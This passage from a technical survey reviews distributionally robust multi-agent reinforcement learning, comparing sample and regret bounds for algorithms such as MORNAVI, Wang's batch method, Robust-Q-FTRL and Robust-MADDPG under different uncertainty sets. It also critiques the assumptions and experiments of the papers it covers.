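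Researchers measure learning of this kind by regret, the sum of these shortfalls over all K training episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall goes to zero. In this example, regret is at least 0.04K, however long the agent trains. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer horizons, where regret grows in proportion to σHK. With a generative model the problem would be trivial, since the agent could directly sample what happens in the bad state.

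The example relies on a transition that never occurs in the nominal environment. A total variation set allows such a transition, but a Kullback–Leibler (KL) set rules it out. Lu and colleagues point out that the difficulty can also arise when the transition is possible but very rare. If the nominal probability of falling into the bad state is 2⁻ᴴ and H is 30 steps, the agent needs about a billion steps to see it once.

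### When unseen states do no harm

Total variation sets become manageable if the worst state is worth exactly zero whatever the agent does. Lu and colleagues call this condition vanishing minimal value. The robust backup then simplifies to

max over α of [ Σ P⁰(s′ | s, a) · min(V(s′), α) − σα ]

The formula contains only next states that the agent can observe. Nature still sends the agent to the worst state, but the agent can know that state's value without having visited it.

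A fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave, is a simple way to satisfy the condition. A crashed drone is in such a state. Vanishing minimal value is slightly more general, because a state can also have a worst-case value of zero if nature can remove the agent's only chance of leaving it.

Adding an artificial fail state to an ordinary decision process changes nothing because the agent never goes there, but in a robust process nature can send the agent there. If we add one to the example with the good and bad states, nature chooses it over the bad state, and the worst-case total is 2.71 whichever recovery action the agent would choose. The problem becomes learnable because the agent no longer needs to know which recovery action is best. This is reasonable if the real environment contains catastrophic failures. Otherwise, the agent prepares for an impossible failure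 and neglects recovery from the bad state, which it can still reach.

Under this condition, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs about S · A · H² · min(H, 1/σ) / ε² episodes for one agent. Each episode has H steps, so the algorithm observes as many transitions as DR-NVI needs with a generative model. They also extend the method to two-player zero-sum games in which a single nature acts in the opponent's favor. The algorithm controls only player 1, and its guarantee holds against any opponent whose policy in each episode depends only on the current state and step.

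### Learning a robust equilibrium by playing

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats the general case, in which every agent has its own interests and its own nature. Its algorithm, MORNAVI (Multiplayer Optimistic Robust Nash Value Iteration), runs three stages in every episode.

The algorithm first estimates the nominal kernel from all transitions observed so far. It then plans backwards as DR-NVI does, but adds a bonus to each agent's robust backup. The bonus is large for joint actions that the agents have rarely tried in a state, and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries. At each state, the algorithm computes an equilibrium using the backups plus bonuses as payoffs. The agents then play the resulting joint policy for one episode and add what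 they observe to the data.

MORNAVI is thus optimistic about what the agents have not yet tried and pessimistic about how the environment may change. Without the bonus, a joint action that went badly the first few times might never be tried again. The algorithm also keeps a second set of estimates with the bonus subtracted. These do not directly affect the agents' choices, but the algorithm sets the size of the bonus using the gap between the two sets, which indicates how much is still unknown.

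Regret in a game is the sum, over episodes, of the most that any agent could have gained in its own worst case by deviating. It does not measure reward that the agents lose while they train, since they train in the nominal environment. For total variation sets, Farhat and colleagues assume that each agent has fail states of its own. They then bound the regret, up to constants and logarithms, by

√( S · (A₁ × … × Aₙ) · H² · min(H, 1/min σᵢ) · K )

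The corresponding number of observed transitions is again the same as for DR-NVI, so under the fail-state assumption, learning without a simulator requires the same order of data as learning with one.

KL sets need no fail states, but their sample bound is much worse. It contains 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal kernel. A KL set lets nature make a rare disaster many times more likely, so the agents have to estimate the probabilities of rare events accurately. The bound also contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for ten steps. Farhat and colleagues write that a further factor of 1/P_min can replace this exponential. The bound also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, even though the game at σ = 0 is an ordinary one that agents can learn from finite data. For small σ, the bound therefore reflects the proof technique more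 than the difficulty of the problem.

Farhat and colleagues motivate online learning with settings such as healthcare, where no good simulator exists and agents must learn in the real world. The nominal environment is then the real one, so the uncertainty set has to represent later changes, such as a different mix of patients, rather than a simulator's errors.

### Why the joint action matters

The product of the Aᵢ also appears in MORNAVI's bounds, and Farhat and colleagues argue that it may be unavoidable. They construct a game without unseen states in which every algorithm has Nash regret at least of order √(K · A₁ × … × Aₙ). They explain that an agent in a robust game has to know the whole kernel to find the worst case, whereas in an ordinary game it can estimate how well it is doing directly from samples.

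The simplified crate example from the first section shows why a robust agent has to keep track of what its partner did, while an ordinary agent does not. Lifting is worth 4.5 there if we take the worst case for each joint action. Suppose the robot records only its own actions and whether the crate reached the shelf. It sees half its lifts succeed, as it would if every lift succeeded with probability 0.5 whatever the partner did. Lifting would then be worth only 4 in the worst case, so the robot can't tell from its records which robust value is right. An ordinary agent values lifting at 5 under either explanation, so it doesn't need to know which is true.

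This argument applies to the standard model, in which nature responds to each joint action separately. The lower bound also concerns Nash equilibria, so by itself it does not rule out learning a robust CCE from less data. The next section covers attempts to avoid the product, including *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* and *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

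### Learning from logged data

*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for learning a robust Nash equilibrium from recorded games when the agents cannot collect new data. It first finds the kernels that are consistent with the records. It then plans for the worst case over both these kernels and the environments in the uncertainty set around each one. For one agent, the method chooses the policy with the highest value in this worst case. For several, it minimises a cautious estimate of what the players could gain by deviating. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded games.

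The guarantee depends on which states and actions the records cover. With one agent, it is enough to cover those a good policy would encounter. Records of equilibrium play are not enough for a game, because identifying an equilibrium requires knowing what would happen if an agent deviated. For example, a log of drivers who always obey the traffic light contains no evidence that ignoring it is dangerous.

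The records therefore have to cover the equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single player, a condition known as unilateral coverage. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes this for a two-player game as a cross in the payoff table, centred on the equilibrium. If five agents have ten actions each, and each agent has a single equilibrium action, the cross contains the equilibrium and nine deviations per agent, or 46 of the 100,000 joint actions. Nobody knows in advance which 46 they are.

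The robust version also requires coverage under the perturbed kernels. This condition fails if nature's choice of kernel would lead the players to a state missing from the data, so requiring it assumes away the problem of unseen states.

In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) doubt that records of large games will meet even the ordinary version of the condition. They argue that a proposed solution usually cannot be verified as an equilibrium from a fixed dataset, so they look for the candidate most likely to be close to one. Their method trains several neural networks to predict the game and penalises strategies for which the predictions differ, including strategies whose possible countermoves are poorly covered by the data. In a bargaining game with 500 to 2,000 recorded plays, it tended to find solutions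 closer to equilibrium than the other methods they tested. The work addresses only gaps in the data and does not include an uncertainty set around the environment.

The table compares the guarantees, up to constant and logarithmic factors. ΠA is the product of the Aᵢ, σ is the smallest radius, and C measures how poorly the records cover the required play. The entry for logged data follows Farhat and colleagues' summary.

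| Source of data | Uncertainty set | Main assumption | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative model (Shi and colleagues) | Total variation | Any state can be queried | S · ΠA · H³ · min(H, 1/σ) / ε² |
| Live play (Farhat and colleagues) | Total variation | Fail states | S · ΠA · H³ · min(H, 1/σ) / ε² |
| Live play (Farhat and colleagues) | KL | No extremely rare transitions | S · ΠA · H⁵ · exp(2H²) / (σ² · P_min · ε²) |
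| Logged data (*Double Pessimism*) | Total variation | Robust unilateral coverage | C · S² · ΠA · H⁴ / ε² |

### Large state spaces

All four bounds grow with the number of states, so none is useful when the state is a list of positions and velocities. The alternative is function approximation, in which the algorithm learns a formula with a limited number of parameters instead of a separate value for every state and joint action.

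Zheng and Lin assume a linear game. Every next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions, and the mixing weights for each state and joint action are known. Nature may change each of the d distributions by up to σ, as in the r-rectangular sets from the first section. The robust backup is then linear in the weights, so the algorithm can estimate it by regression. Assuming vanishing minimal value for every agent, its regret in learning a robust CCE is of order

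d · H · min(H, 1/min σᵢ) · √K

The number of states and the number of joint actions no longer appear explicitly, but d may depend on them. A game without special structure is also linear, with one distribution for each state and joint action, so d would be ten million in the earlier example with five agents and 100 states. The method helps only if a few shared factors determine the dynamics and the designer knows how they combine.

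Coarse correlated equilibria cause another difficulty because, as in the fishing game, a tiny change in the payoffs can move the equilibrium and greatly change the agents' values. A small estimation error at one step could therefore become a large one at the step before. Zheng and Lin's algorithm rounds the estimated payoffs to a fixed grid before computing the equilibrium. Nearby estimates then usually lead to the same joint policy, which is an approximate equilibrium under each of those estimates.

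The regret bound also needs conditions on the mixing weights and the dynamics. Zheng and Lin show that without these conditions, the sum of the exploration bonuses in their analysis can grow in proportion to K, even with three states, two actions and two steps. One condition is that the nominal kernel spreads its probability over a continuous space, with no positive probability on any single point. An isolated fail state, which they suggest as a way to ensure vanishing minimal value, would violate this condition, but a region of fail states would not.

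They test the algorithm on a game with two players, three steps and five states, one of them a fail state, so this bound does not cover their experiment. As the chance of failure in the test environment rises, the robust policy loses less reward than one from a non-robust algorithm. They designed the game to bring out this contrast, so the result is weak evidence of how often the contrast would occur elsewhere.

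Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, drop the linear structure and allow richer function classes, including neural networks. One class of functions represents each agent's worst-case values. A second represents the counterparts of the ceiling α, so the algorithm need not solve a separate optimisation for every state and joint action. For each deterministic joint policy, the algorithm fits both functions to the data, then scores the policy by its estimated worst-case value, minus a penalty if the fitted values are inconsistent with the robust Bellman equation. The agents play an equilibrium of the game in which they choose among these policies.

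The main assumption is completeness: the robust backup of any function in the first class must also belong to that class. The second class must approximate the best ceilings, and the proof assumes both classes are finite. Total variation sets still need an assumption that rules out unseen states. Under these assumptions, regret grows with √K and with a coefficient that measures how well a good fit to the nominal data predicts worst-case values. In experiments with total variation sets, the method performed much better than its non-robust counterpart when transitions changed, and nearly as well as an exact robust method that stores every value separately.

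Ghosh and colleagues emphasise that their bound does not explicitly depend on the number of states or joint actions. It can still depend on them through the coefficient, which for an unstructured game is about S times the number of joint actions. The sample bound then grows with the square of that product, which is worse than MORNAVI's. The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of non-random joint policies. If the agents may use any such policy, this logarithm equals S · H times the logarithm of the number of joint actions, so it also grows with the number of states.

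Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The algorithm as written evaluates every deterministic joint policy in every episode. With five agents, ten actions per agent, 100 states and 20 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such policies.

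## Learning without sampling every joint action

DR-NVI, the simulator method from the previous section, must sample every joint action, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ordinary Markov games had the same problem until 2021, when researchers found algorithms for which the amount of data needed hardly depends on the number of agents. These algorithms do not carry over directly to robust games with total variation sets, because the average of several worst cases differs from the worst case of the average. Researchers can either choose an uncertainty set that removes this difference or keep the total variation set and collect samples differently.

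### How ordinary games avoid the cost

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lets each agent learn as though it were alone. An agent keeps one value estimate per state and a set of probabilities for its own actions. It never builds a table of joint actions, which would have 10¹² entries for 100 states and ten agents with ten actions each.

In each state, the agent treats its choice of action as a bandit problem, in which it observes the reward only for the action it tries. The rewards drift over time because the other agents are learning too. Adversarial bandit algorithms are designed to handle this drift. After enough rounds, an agent that uses one has received, on average, almost as much reward as it would have by playing any single action throughout.

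If every agent achieves this in a one-round game, their past play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random, without revealing which, and all agents play their strategies from that round. An agent that ignores the mediator must choose an action without knowing the round, and no such action would have earned much more.

V-learning applies this idea at every state and step. It finds an ε-approximate CCE after about H⁵ · S · A\* / ε² episodes, where A\* is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. The resulting policy depends on the history of play, but later methods, such as the one in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), learn CCEs that depend only on the current state and step. With a generative model, the algorithm in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues,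 2022) needs about H⁴ · S · ΣAᵢ / ε² samples, where ΣAᵢ is the sum of the agents' action counts. For five agents with ten actions each, 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 1, this formula gives 800 million samples, compared with 1.6 trillion if it used the product of the action counts instead of the sum.

These methods all rely on averaging. When an agent tries action aᵢ, the others draw their actions from their current policies, and the environment returns one next state s′. In any one round, V(s′) may be above or below the expected value under the induced kernel, but on average it equals that value. The errors cancel over many rounds, so the agent does not need to observe the others' actions.

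### Why one next state is not enough

An example from Yue Wang's *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows why this fails for total variation sets. One state is worth 0, another is worth 1, and σ = 1/2. An agent's action is fixed, and its partner chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of the two joint actions always leads to the state worth 0, and the other to the state worth 1.

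In the standard model, nature responds to each joint action separately. It cannot lower the value of the joint action that leads to the state worth 0. For the joint action that leads to the state worth 1, it moves half the probability to the bad state, which lowers the value to 1/2. The average of the two robust backups is therefore 1/4. If we average the distributions first, the agent reaches each state with probability 1/2. Nature then moves all of the good state's probability to the bad state, and the robust backup is 0. Averaging first gives a lower value because nature can use its whole budget, whereas half the budget has no effect in the standard model because it falls on a joint action that already leads to the worst state.

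Now suppose a third joint action leads to each state with probability 1/2, so its robust backup is 0. A learner that sees one next state per round can only give each state a score. The scores must be 0 and 1/2 to be right for the two deterministic joint actions, but these scores average 1/4 for the third joint action instead of 0. No choice of scores is right on average for all three joint actions, and further rounds don't remove the error.

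### Contamination sets keep the backup linear

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Yuchen Jiao and Gen Li, uses contamination sets, where nature picks the next state with probability σ. The robust backup is

(1 − σ) · Σ P⁰(s′ | s, **a**) V(s′) + σ · min V

This is linear in P⁰, so averaging before or after taking the worst case gives the same result, which is 1/4 in Wang's example. A single next state is therefore enough again, scored as (1 − σ) · V(s′) + σ · min V.

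The algorithm extends that of Li and colleagues. It works back from the last step and runs many rounds at each step. In every round, for each agent, state and action of that agent, it draws the other agents' actions from their current policies and asks the simulator for one next state. It adds the score to a running average for the agent's action. The agent's new policy then favours actions with high averages, with probabilities that grow exponentially in the average. A weighted mixture of the policies from all rounds is an ε-robust CCE after about

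H³ · S · ΣAᵢ · min(H, 1/σ) / ε²

samples. Jiao and Li also prove a lower bound with A\* in place of the sum, so their algorithm is optimal for a fixed number of agents, up to constants and logarithms. In two-player zero-sum games, it learns a robust Nash equilibrium at the same cost.

However, contamination sets provide only limited robustness. The term σ · min V is the same for every joint action, so it cannot affect what the agents do at the current step. Without it, the game is an ordinary one in which the agents multiply the value of the next state by 1 − σ. Planning for contamination is therefore the same as giving future rewards less weight. At σ = 0.1, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

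With a contamination set and σ = 0.1, the risky action from the first section is worth 0.9 × 6.8 = 6.12 and the safe one 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85. The risky action stays ahead for every σ below 1 because a contamination set takes the same share of probability from every outcome. A total variation set takes probability from the best outcomes first, so the agent switches to the safe action at σ of about 0.086. Contamination sets suit breakdowns that are equally likely whatever the agents do, such as a power cut, but not a simulator that is more wrong about some actions than others.

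### Averaging over the other agents first

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) keeps total variation distance but moves the centre of the set to the induced kernel, which is the nominal kernel averaged over the other agents' actions. For each action of agent i, the new set, which the paper calls "fictitious", contains every next-state distribution within σᵢ of that average. This is the calculation that gives 0 in Wang's example.

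When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent then faces a standard single-agent robust decision process, with one uncertainty set for each combination of a state and one of the agent's own actions. Shi, Gai and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists.

The robust backup is still non-linear in the induced kernel, so their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, cannot learn from single next states either. In every round it draws N next states for each agent, state and action of that agent, with the other agents following their current policies. The observed frequencies approximate the induced kernel, and their robust backup serves as the feedback for that round. The number of rounds per step grows with H³/ε², and N grows with H² · min(H, 1/min σᵢ)/ε². The total is about

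H⁶ · S · ΣAᵢ · min(H, 1/min σᵢ) / ε⁴

samples. Shi, Gai and colleagues report that this was the first algorithm to avoid exponential growth in any kind of robust Markov game.

The justification for the new fictitious sets comes from behavioural economics. In experiments with games, people tend to work out an expected outcome over what the other players might do and then judge how risky it is. The standard model reverses this order, calculating the risk of each joint action and then averaging. This is a good reason to use fictitious sets to predict how people will play, but a weaker reason to use them in robots, because a designer can choose how a robot treats risk and mainly needs the set to match the simulator's likely errors.

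### Does the set still describe the environment?

In the simulator for the simplified crate example from the first section, the robots always succeed if both lift and always fail if only one does. Under a fictitious set with σ = 0.1, a lifting robot's chance of success can fall by 0.1, however often its partner lifts. The last column of the table shows how often joint lifting would have to fail to cause that fall by itself.

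| Partner lifts | Success in the simulator | Worst case | Success when both lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| One time in ten | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The crate, the shelf and the simulator are the same in all three rows. Yet a robot with a diligent partner prepares only for joint lifting that fails one time in ten, while a robot with a lazy partner prepares for joint lifting that never works. The set therefore depends on the partner's behavior as well as the environment.

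The partner could also be the cause. In the middle row, success falls to 0.4 if the simulator is exactly right but the partner lifts 40% of the time instead of 50%. Shi, Gai and colleagues intend the set to include such changes, and describe each agent's opponent as an "overall environment" player that can manipulate both the dynamics and the other agents' policies. Such a set is reasonable for an agent that wants one margin of error for everything that could go wrong after its own action. But it covers more than environment uncertainty, and it cannot distinguish a bad simulator from an unreliable partner.

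The set covers the errors that the standard model allows, because if a kernel is within σ of the nominal one for every joint action, its induced kernel is within σ too. A worst-case value computed with fictitious sets for independent policies is therefore a valid guarantee under the standard sets, though it may be lower than necessary. An equilibrium for one kind of set need not be an equilibrium for the other.

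Fictitious sets also complicate the definition of a CCE. The mediator draws a set of independent policies, one per agent, and an agent's value is the average of its robust values over the possible draws. This value can depend on who randomises, even when the actions and next states have the same probabilities. In Wang's example, the agent's value is 0 if the partner tosses the coin. If the mediator tosses it and tells the partner what to do, each draw is a fixed joint action, and the average is 1/4. With the standard sets, the value is 1/4 in both cases.

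(As printed, the definition also lets a deviating agent respond to each draw separately. Only mixtures of robust Nash equilibria would satisfy that condition. The usual definition of a CCE compares obeying with a single deviation chosen before the draw, which is presumably what the paper means.)

### Batches of samples for the standard set

Wang keeps the total variation set around every joint action and changes the feedback instead. Several next states from the same joint action provide information that a single one does not. If the joint action leads to the same state every time, its outcome is probably deterministic, whereas if two states are equally likely, both will soon appear.

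The estimate is the robust backup computed from the frequencies observed in the batch. For the joint action that leads to each state with probability 1/2, the true backup is 0, but the estimate averages 1/4 with one sample, 1/8 with two and about 0.02 with a hundred. Batches with too many good states raise the estimate, and batches with too few don't offset this because the estimate cannot fall below zero.

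Wang proves that with n samples the average estimate is too high by at most 1/(4√n) times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. The bound is the same for any number of states, because the robust backup depends only on the probability that the next state's value exceeds each threshold. A batch of n samples estimates each of these probabilities to within about 1/(2√n).

The algorithm works back from the last step, where the agents know all the payoffs and need no samples. At each earlier step, it repeats the following round many times in every state:

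1. Each agent independently draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns n next states for the resulting joint action.
3. Each agent computes the robust backup of the observed frequencies, using its own values and radius, and adds its reward.
4. Each agent lowers the weight of the action it played. The reduction is larger if the payoff was poor or if the agent rarely plays that action.

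The weights determine the probabilities for the next round. The algorithm, called exponential weights with implicit exploration, reduces a rarely played action's weight by more each time because it does so less often. It divides the loss by the action's probability plus a small constant, instead of by the probability alone, so that one bad round doesn't rule out the action.

After the last round, the mediator's policy is to pick a past round at random and have each agent draw an action from the probabilities it had in that round. Storing this policy takes one number per round for each action of each agent, so the algorithm never needs a table of joint actions. The algorithm uses the average payoff over the rounds as the state's value for the previous step.

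The bound contains A\* instead of the sum of the action counts because all agents use the same batch. Each agent needs to know that all n next states came from the same joint action, but not what the other agents did. The lifting robot in the previous section lacked this information, because each entry in its records could have come from a different action of its partner.

The number of rounds and the batch size both grow with 1/ε², so the total is about

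S · A\* · H⁵ · D⁴ / ε⁴, where D = max over i of min(H, 1/σᵢ)

If every radius is zero, one sample per round is enough, and the bound falls to S · A\* · H⁵ / ε². With any positive radius, however small, the bound again grows as 1/ε⁴. This jump is an artifact of the analysis. Nature can lower a policy's total reward by at most σH²/2, so if σ is below ε/H², an ordinary CCE with an error of ε/2 is also an ε-robust CCE.

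Wang leaves other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and learning by live play to future work. Live play is a serious obstacle for this method because agents in a physical environment cannot return to the same state thousands of times and repeat the same joint action.

### When the batches pay off

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang's bound is smaller than DR-NVI's when

(A₁ × … × Aₙ) / A\* > H² · D³ / ε²

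With H = 10, σ = 0.5 for every agent and ε = 0.1, D is 2 and the right-hand side is 80,000. If each agent has ten actions, the left-hand side is 10,000 for five agents and 100,000 for six, so the new bound is smaller with six or more agents. The table gives the number of samples per state under each bound.

| Method | Uncertainty set | 5 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
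| DR-NVI | Total variation, each joint action | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Wang | Total variation, each joint action | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Total variation, induced kernel | 1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | 1 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |

Only DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm solve the same problem. σ = 0.5 means something different for each kind of set, so the small numbers for contamination sets do not show that Jiao and Li have a better algorithm. A contamination set lies inside the total variation set with the same σ, so it requires less protection. Shi, Gai and colleagues likewise warn against comparing their bound directly with earlier ones. A designer should decide which errors the agents need to withstand before comparing the bounds.

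The crossover also depends on the radius. If σ is above zero but at most 0.1, D rises to 10 and the new bound is smaller only with nine or more agents. Constants could move the crossover much further. Wang's explicit formulas for the number of rounds and the batch size give about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples per state for six agents, 100 states and a 5% chance of failure, roughly 45,000 times the number in the table. The constants in the DR-NVI bound are unspecified, so the true crossover is unknown.

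The result does show that the data needed for a robust CCE need not grow exponentially with the number of agents, even with the standard set. The lower bound of Farhat and colleagues still holds for Nash equilibria, which can take exponentially many samples to learn in ordinary games too.

It is unclear how much further the number of samples can fall. The lower bound for DR-NVI's setting depends on S and A\* in the same way as Wang's bound but is smaller by a factor of H² · D³ / ε², which is 80,000 in this example. This lower bound applies to methods that decide in advance which joint actions to sample, whereas Wang's algorithm chooses them as it learns.

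### Decentralised learning with small uncertainty sets

*Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already adapted V-learning to robust games. The agents learn by playing episodes, without a generative model, and each agent updates only its own values and policy. The main change is to replace the value of the observed next state with an estimate of the robust backup.

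The algorithm learns a robust correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than a CCE. In this equilibrium, no agent can raise its worst-case return by switching to another action after seeing the one the mediator recommends. The bound is about S · A\*² · H⁵ / ε² episodes and again does not contain the product of the action counts.

This bound looks better than the later ones, but it depends on strong assumptions. Ma and colleagues assume that the agents can estimate the robust backup accurately. For total variation sets, the agents cannot do this from a single next state, so the assumption removes the main difficulty.

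They also limit the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the most that the probability of any next state can vary. Their main theorem requires a diameter of at most ε/(SH²), which is 0.00001 for 100 states, ten steps and ε = 0.1. Nature can then lower a policy's total reward by at most ε/4, so an ordinary equilibrium would be nearly as robust.

Another theorem in the paper allows a diameter of up to p_min/H, where p_min is the smallest probability of visiting any given state at any step of training. The agents must therefore visit every state regularly. Since p_min cannot exceed 1/S, the limit on the diameter in this example is at most 0.001. The number of episodes also grows by a factor of 1/p_min², which is at least 10,000 here.

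As printed, the definition of the diameter also compares different joint actions in the same state. A small diameter would then mean that the agents' choices hardly affect the next state, a condition that most games of interest don't meet. Ma and colleagues name weaker limits on the diameter as a goal for future work.

### Large state spaces

In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) combine fictitious sets with linear function approximation. They assume that each agent's induced kernel is linear in d known features of the state and that agent's own action, whatever policies the other agents follow.

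Zheng and Lin's linear game instead uses features of the joint action. In a game without special structure, Gai and Shi need only S · A\* features. For five agents with ten actions each and 100 states, this reduces d from ten million to 1,000.

With a generative model, the algorithm needs about H⁹ · d³ / ε⁴ samples to learn a robust CCE. The state space can be infinite, so the algorithm queries a carefully chosen finite set of states and actions and generalises from them. The bound grows with the cube of d, so the algorithm needs a very large number of samples unless a few features describe the game. With d = 1,000, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10²² samples. Robust-Q-FTRL, which stores every value separately, needs about 10¹⁴ samples for the same five agents and 100 states if σ = 0.5.

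Gai and Shi also study learning by live play. To deal with unseen states, they let the training environment vary within the uncertainty set instead of assuming fail states. Their algorithm keeps optimistic values to guide exploration and pessimistic values to steer the training environment towards harmful transitions, so the agents experience the bad states during training.

The regret over K episodes is of order d · A\* · H² · √K, which does not include the product of the agents' action counts. The method works only if someone can change the transition probabilities during training, which is possible in an adjustable simulator but not in a hospital that treats real patients.

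## Training neural-network agents against an adversarial nature

The algorithms in the last two sections calculate the worst case from estimates of the next-state probabilities. Neural-network agents usually learn without estimating these probabilities, so nature can instead be another neural network that learns which errors do the most harm, as in single-agent adversarial training.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced Robust-MADDPG, the first such algorithm for robust Markov games. Researchers often cite it for model uncertainty in general, but the algorithm and all its experiments vary only the rewards, not the transition kernel. It is now mainly of historical interest because several later methods vary the transition kernel.

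### One adversary for each agent

Robust-MADDPG extends MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. In MADDPG, each agent has an actor network, which chooses its action, and a critic network, which estimates its long-run reward from the state and the joint action. During training, the critics receive all agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each actor uses only its own agent's observations. This arrangement, known as centralised training with decentralised execution, helps because an agent's induced kernel changes as the others learn, whereas the consequences of a given joint action stay the same.

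Robust-MADDPG gives each agent i a third network, which plays nature against that agent alone. Its output π⁰ᵢ(s, **a**) is the reward that agent i receives for joint action **a** in state s. Suppose that the agents took joint action **a** in state s and reached state s′. The three networks learn from this step as follows:

1. The critic moves its estimate Qᵢ(s, **a**) towards π⁰ᵢ(s, **a**) + γ · Qᵢ(s′, **a**′), where **a**′ is the joint action that the actors would choose in s′. The reward in this target comes from the nature network, not from the simulator.
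2. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
3. The nature network lowers π⁰ᵢ(s, **a**), but pays a penalty of η times the squared difference between its output and the reward that the agent observed.

The third update does not use the critic, because changing a reward has no effect on where the agents go next. Nature can therefore pick the lowest reward allowed at each step without planning ahead. The penalty replaces the uncertainty set by keeping the output near the observed reward. Zhang and colleagues found that a weight η of 0.01 was too small to keep it there, and that values from 0.1 to 1 generally worked.

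Their definition of a robust Markov game also allows uncertain transitions, but they fix the transition kernel "for simplicity". This is a large simplification for a paper motivated by the gap between simulated and real car racing, since much of that gap comes from the physics. In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published alongside the paper, one reviewer asked for a much fuller explanation of this choice.

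### Four games with noisy rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in particle environments, which are simple two-dimensional worlds where agents move among landmarks. They compared it with MADDPG and, in two of the games, with M3DDPG, a variant that trains each agent to handle the worst actions the other agents could take. They added random noise of size λ to the rewards and trained each method for 50,000 or 100,000 episodes, depending on the game.

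In cooperative navigation, three agents have to occupy three landmarks without colliding. Over five runs per setting, all three methods succeeded almost every time when there was no noise. As noise increased, both baselines had difficulty learning, while Robust-MADDPG reached much higher success rates.

In keep-away, one agent tries to occupy a target landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. The adversary cannot observe which landmark is the target and has to infer it from the agent's movements. Zhang and colleagues trained five agents and five adversaries with each method and ran every pairing for 1,000 episodes, so each table entry covers 25 pairings. The table shows how many steps per episode the agent held the target against an adversary trained with MADDPG.

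| Agent's training method | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| M3DDPG | 16.67 | 9.61 | 4.19 | 1.47 |
| Robust-MADDPG | 5.05 | 10.15 | 7.21 | 5.35 |

The robust agent held the target almost four times as long as the MADDPG agent at the highest noise level, but less than a third as long without noise. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.4 to ±3.1 steps, so the robust agent's shortfall without noise is the clearest difference in the table. The 25 comparisons reuse the same five agents and five adversaries, so they are not independent.

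In physical deception, two agents try to reach a target while hiding its location from an adversary. At λ = 2, against a MADDPG adversary, the robust agents reached the target in 86% of episodes and the ordinary agents in 68%. But the robust agents were worse at hiding the target: the adversary found it in 66% of episodes when facing them and 54% when facing the ordinary agents. Against an adversary trained with Robust-MADDPG, the robust agents hid the target less well than the ordinary agents at every noise level.

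In predator-prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey. Both sides did better with robust training at every noise level, including zero, but the differences are smaller than the margins of error in the paper. Without noise, for example, robust predators touched an ordinary prey 3.40 times per episode, while ordinary predators touched it 2.31 times.

### Caution or noise reduction?

A trained actor chooses actions without seeing rewards, so reward noise can affect it only during training. The dynamics were the same in training and testing. The experiments therefore measure how well agents learn from noisy rewards, not how well they cope when the real environment differs from the simulator.

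Worst-case planning should make no difference to these agents. The noise level λ is the same for every state and joint action, so the lowest possible reward is presumably the true reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, as in the earlier example where every payoff could be off by the same α.

The gains more likely come from the nature network filtering out the noise. If the program averages both parts of its objective over the same data, the network's best output is the average observed reward minus 1/(2η). The critic then learns from an average instead of single noisy rewards, and the constant again does not affect the agents' choices. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison in which nature always picks the lowest valid reward, but the published paper does not include it.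 Training the same network without the adversarial term would be another simple test.

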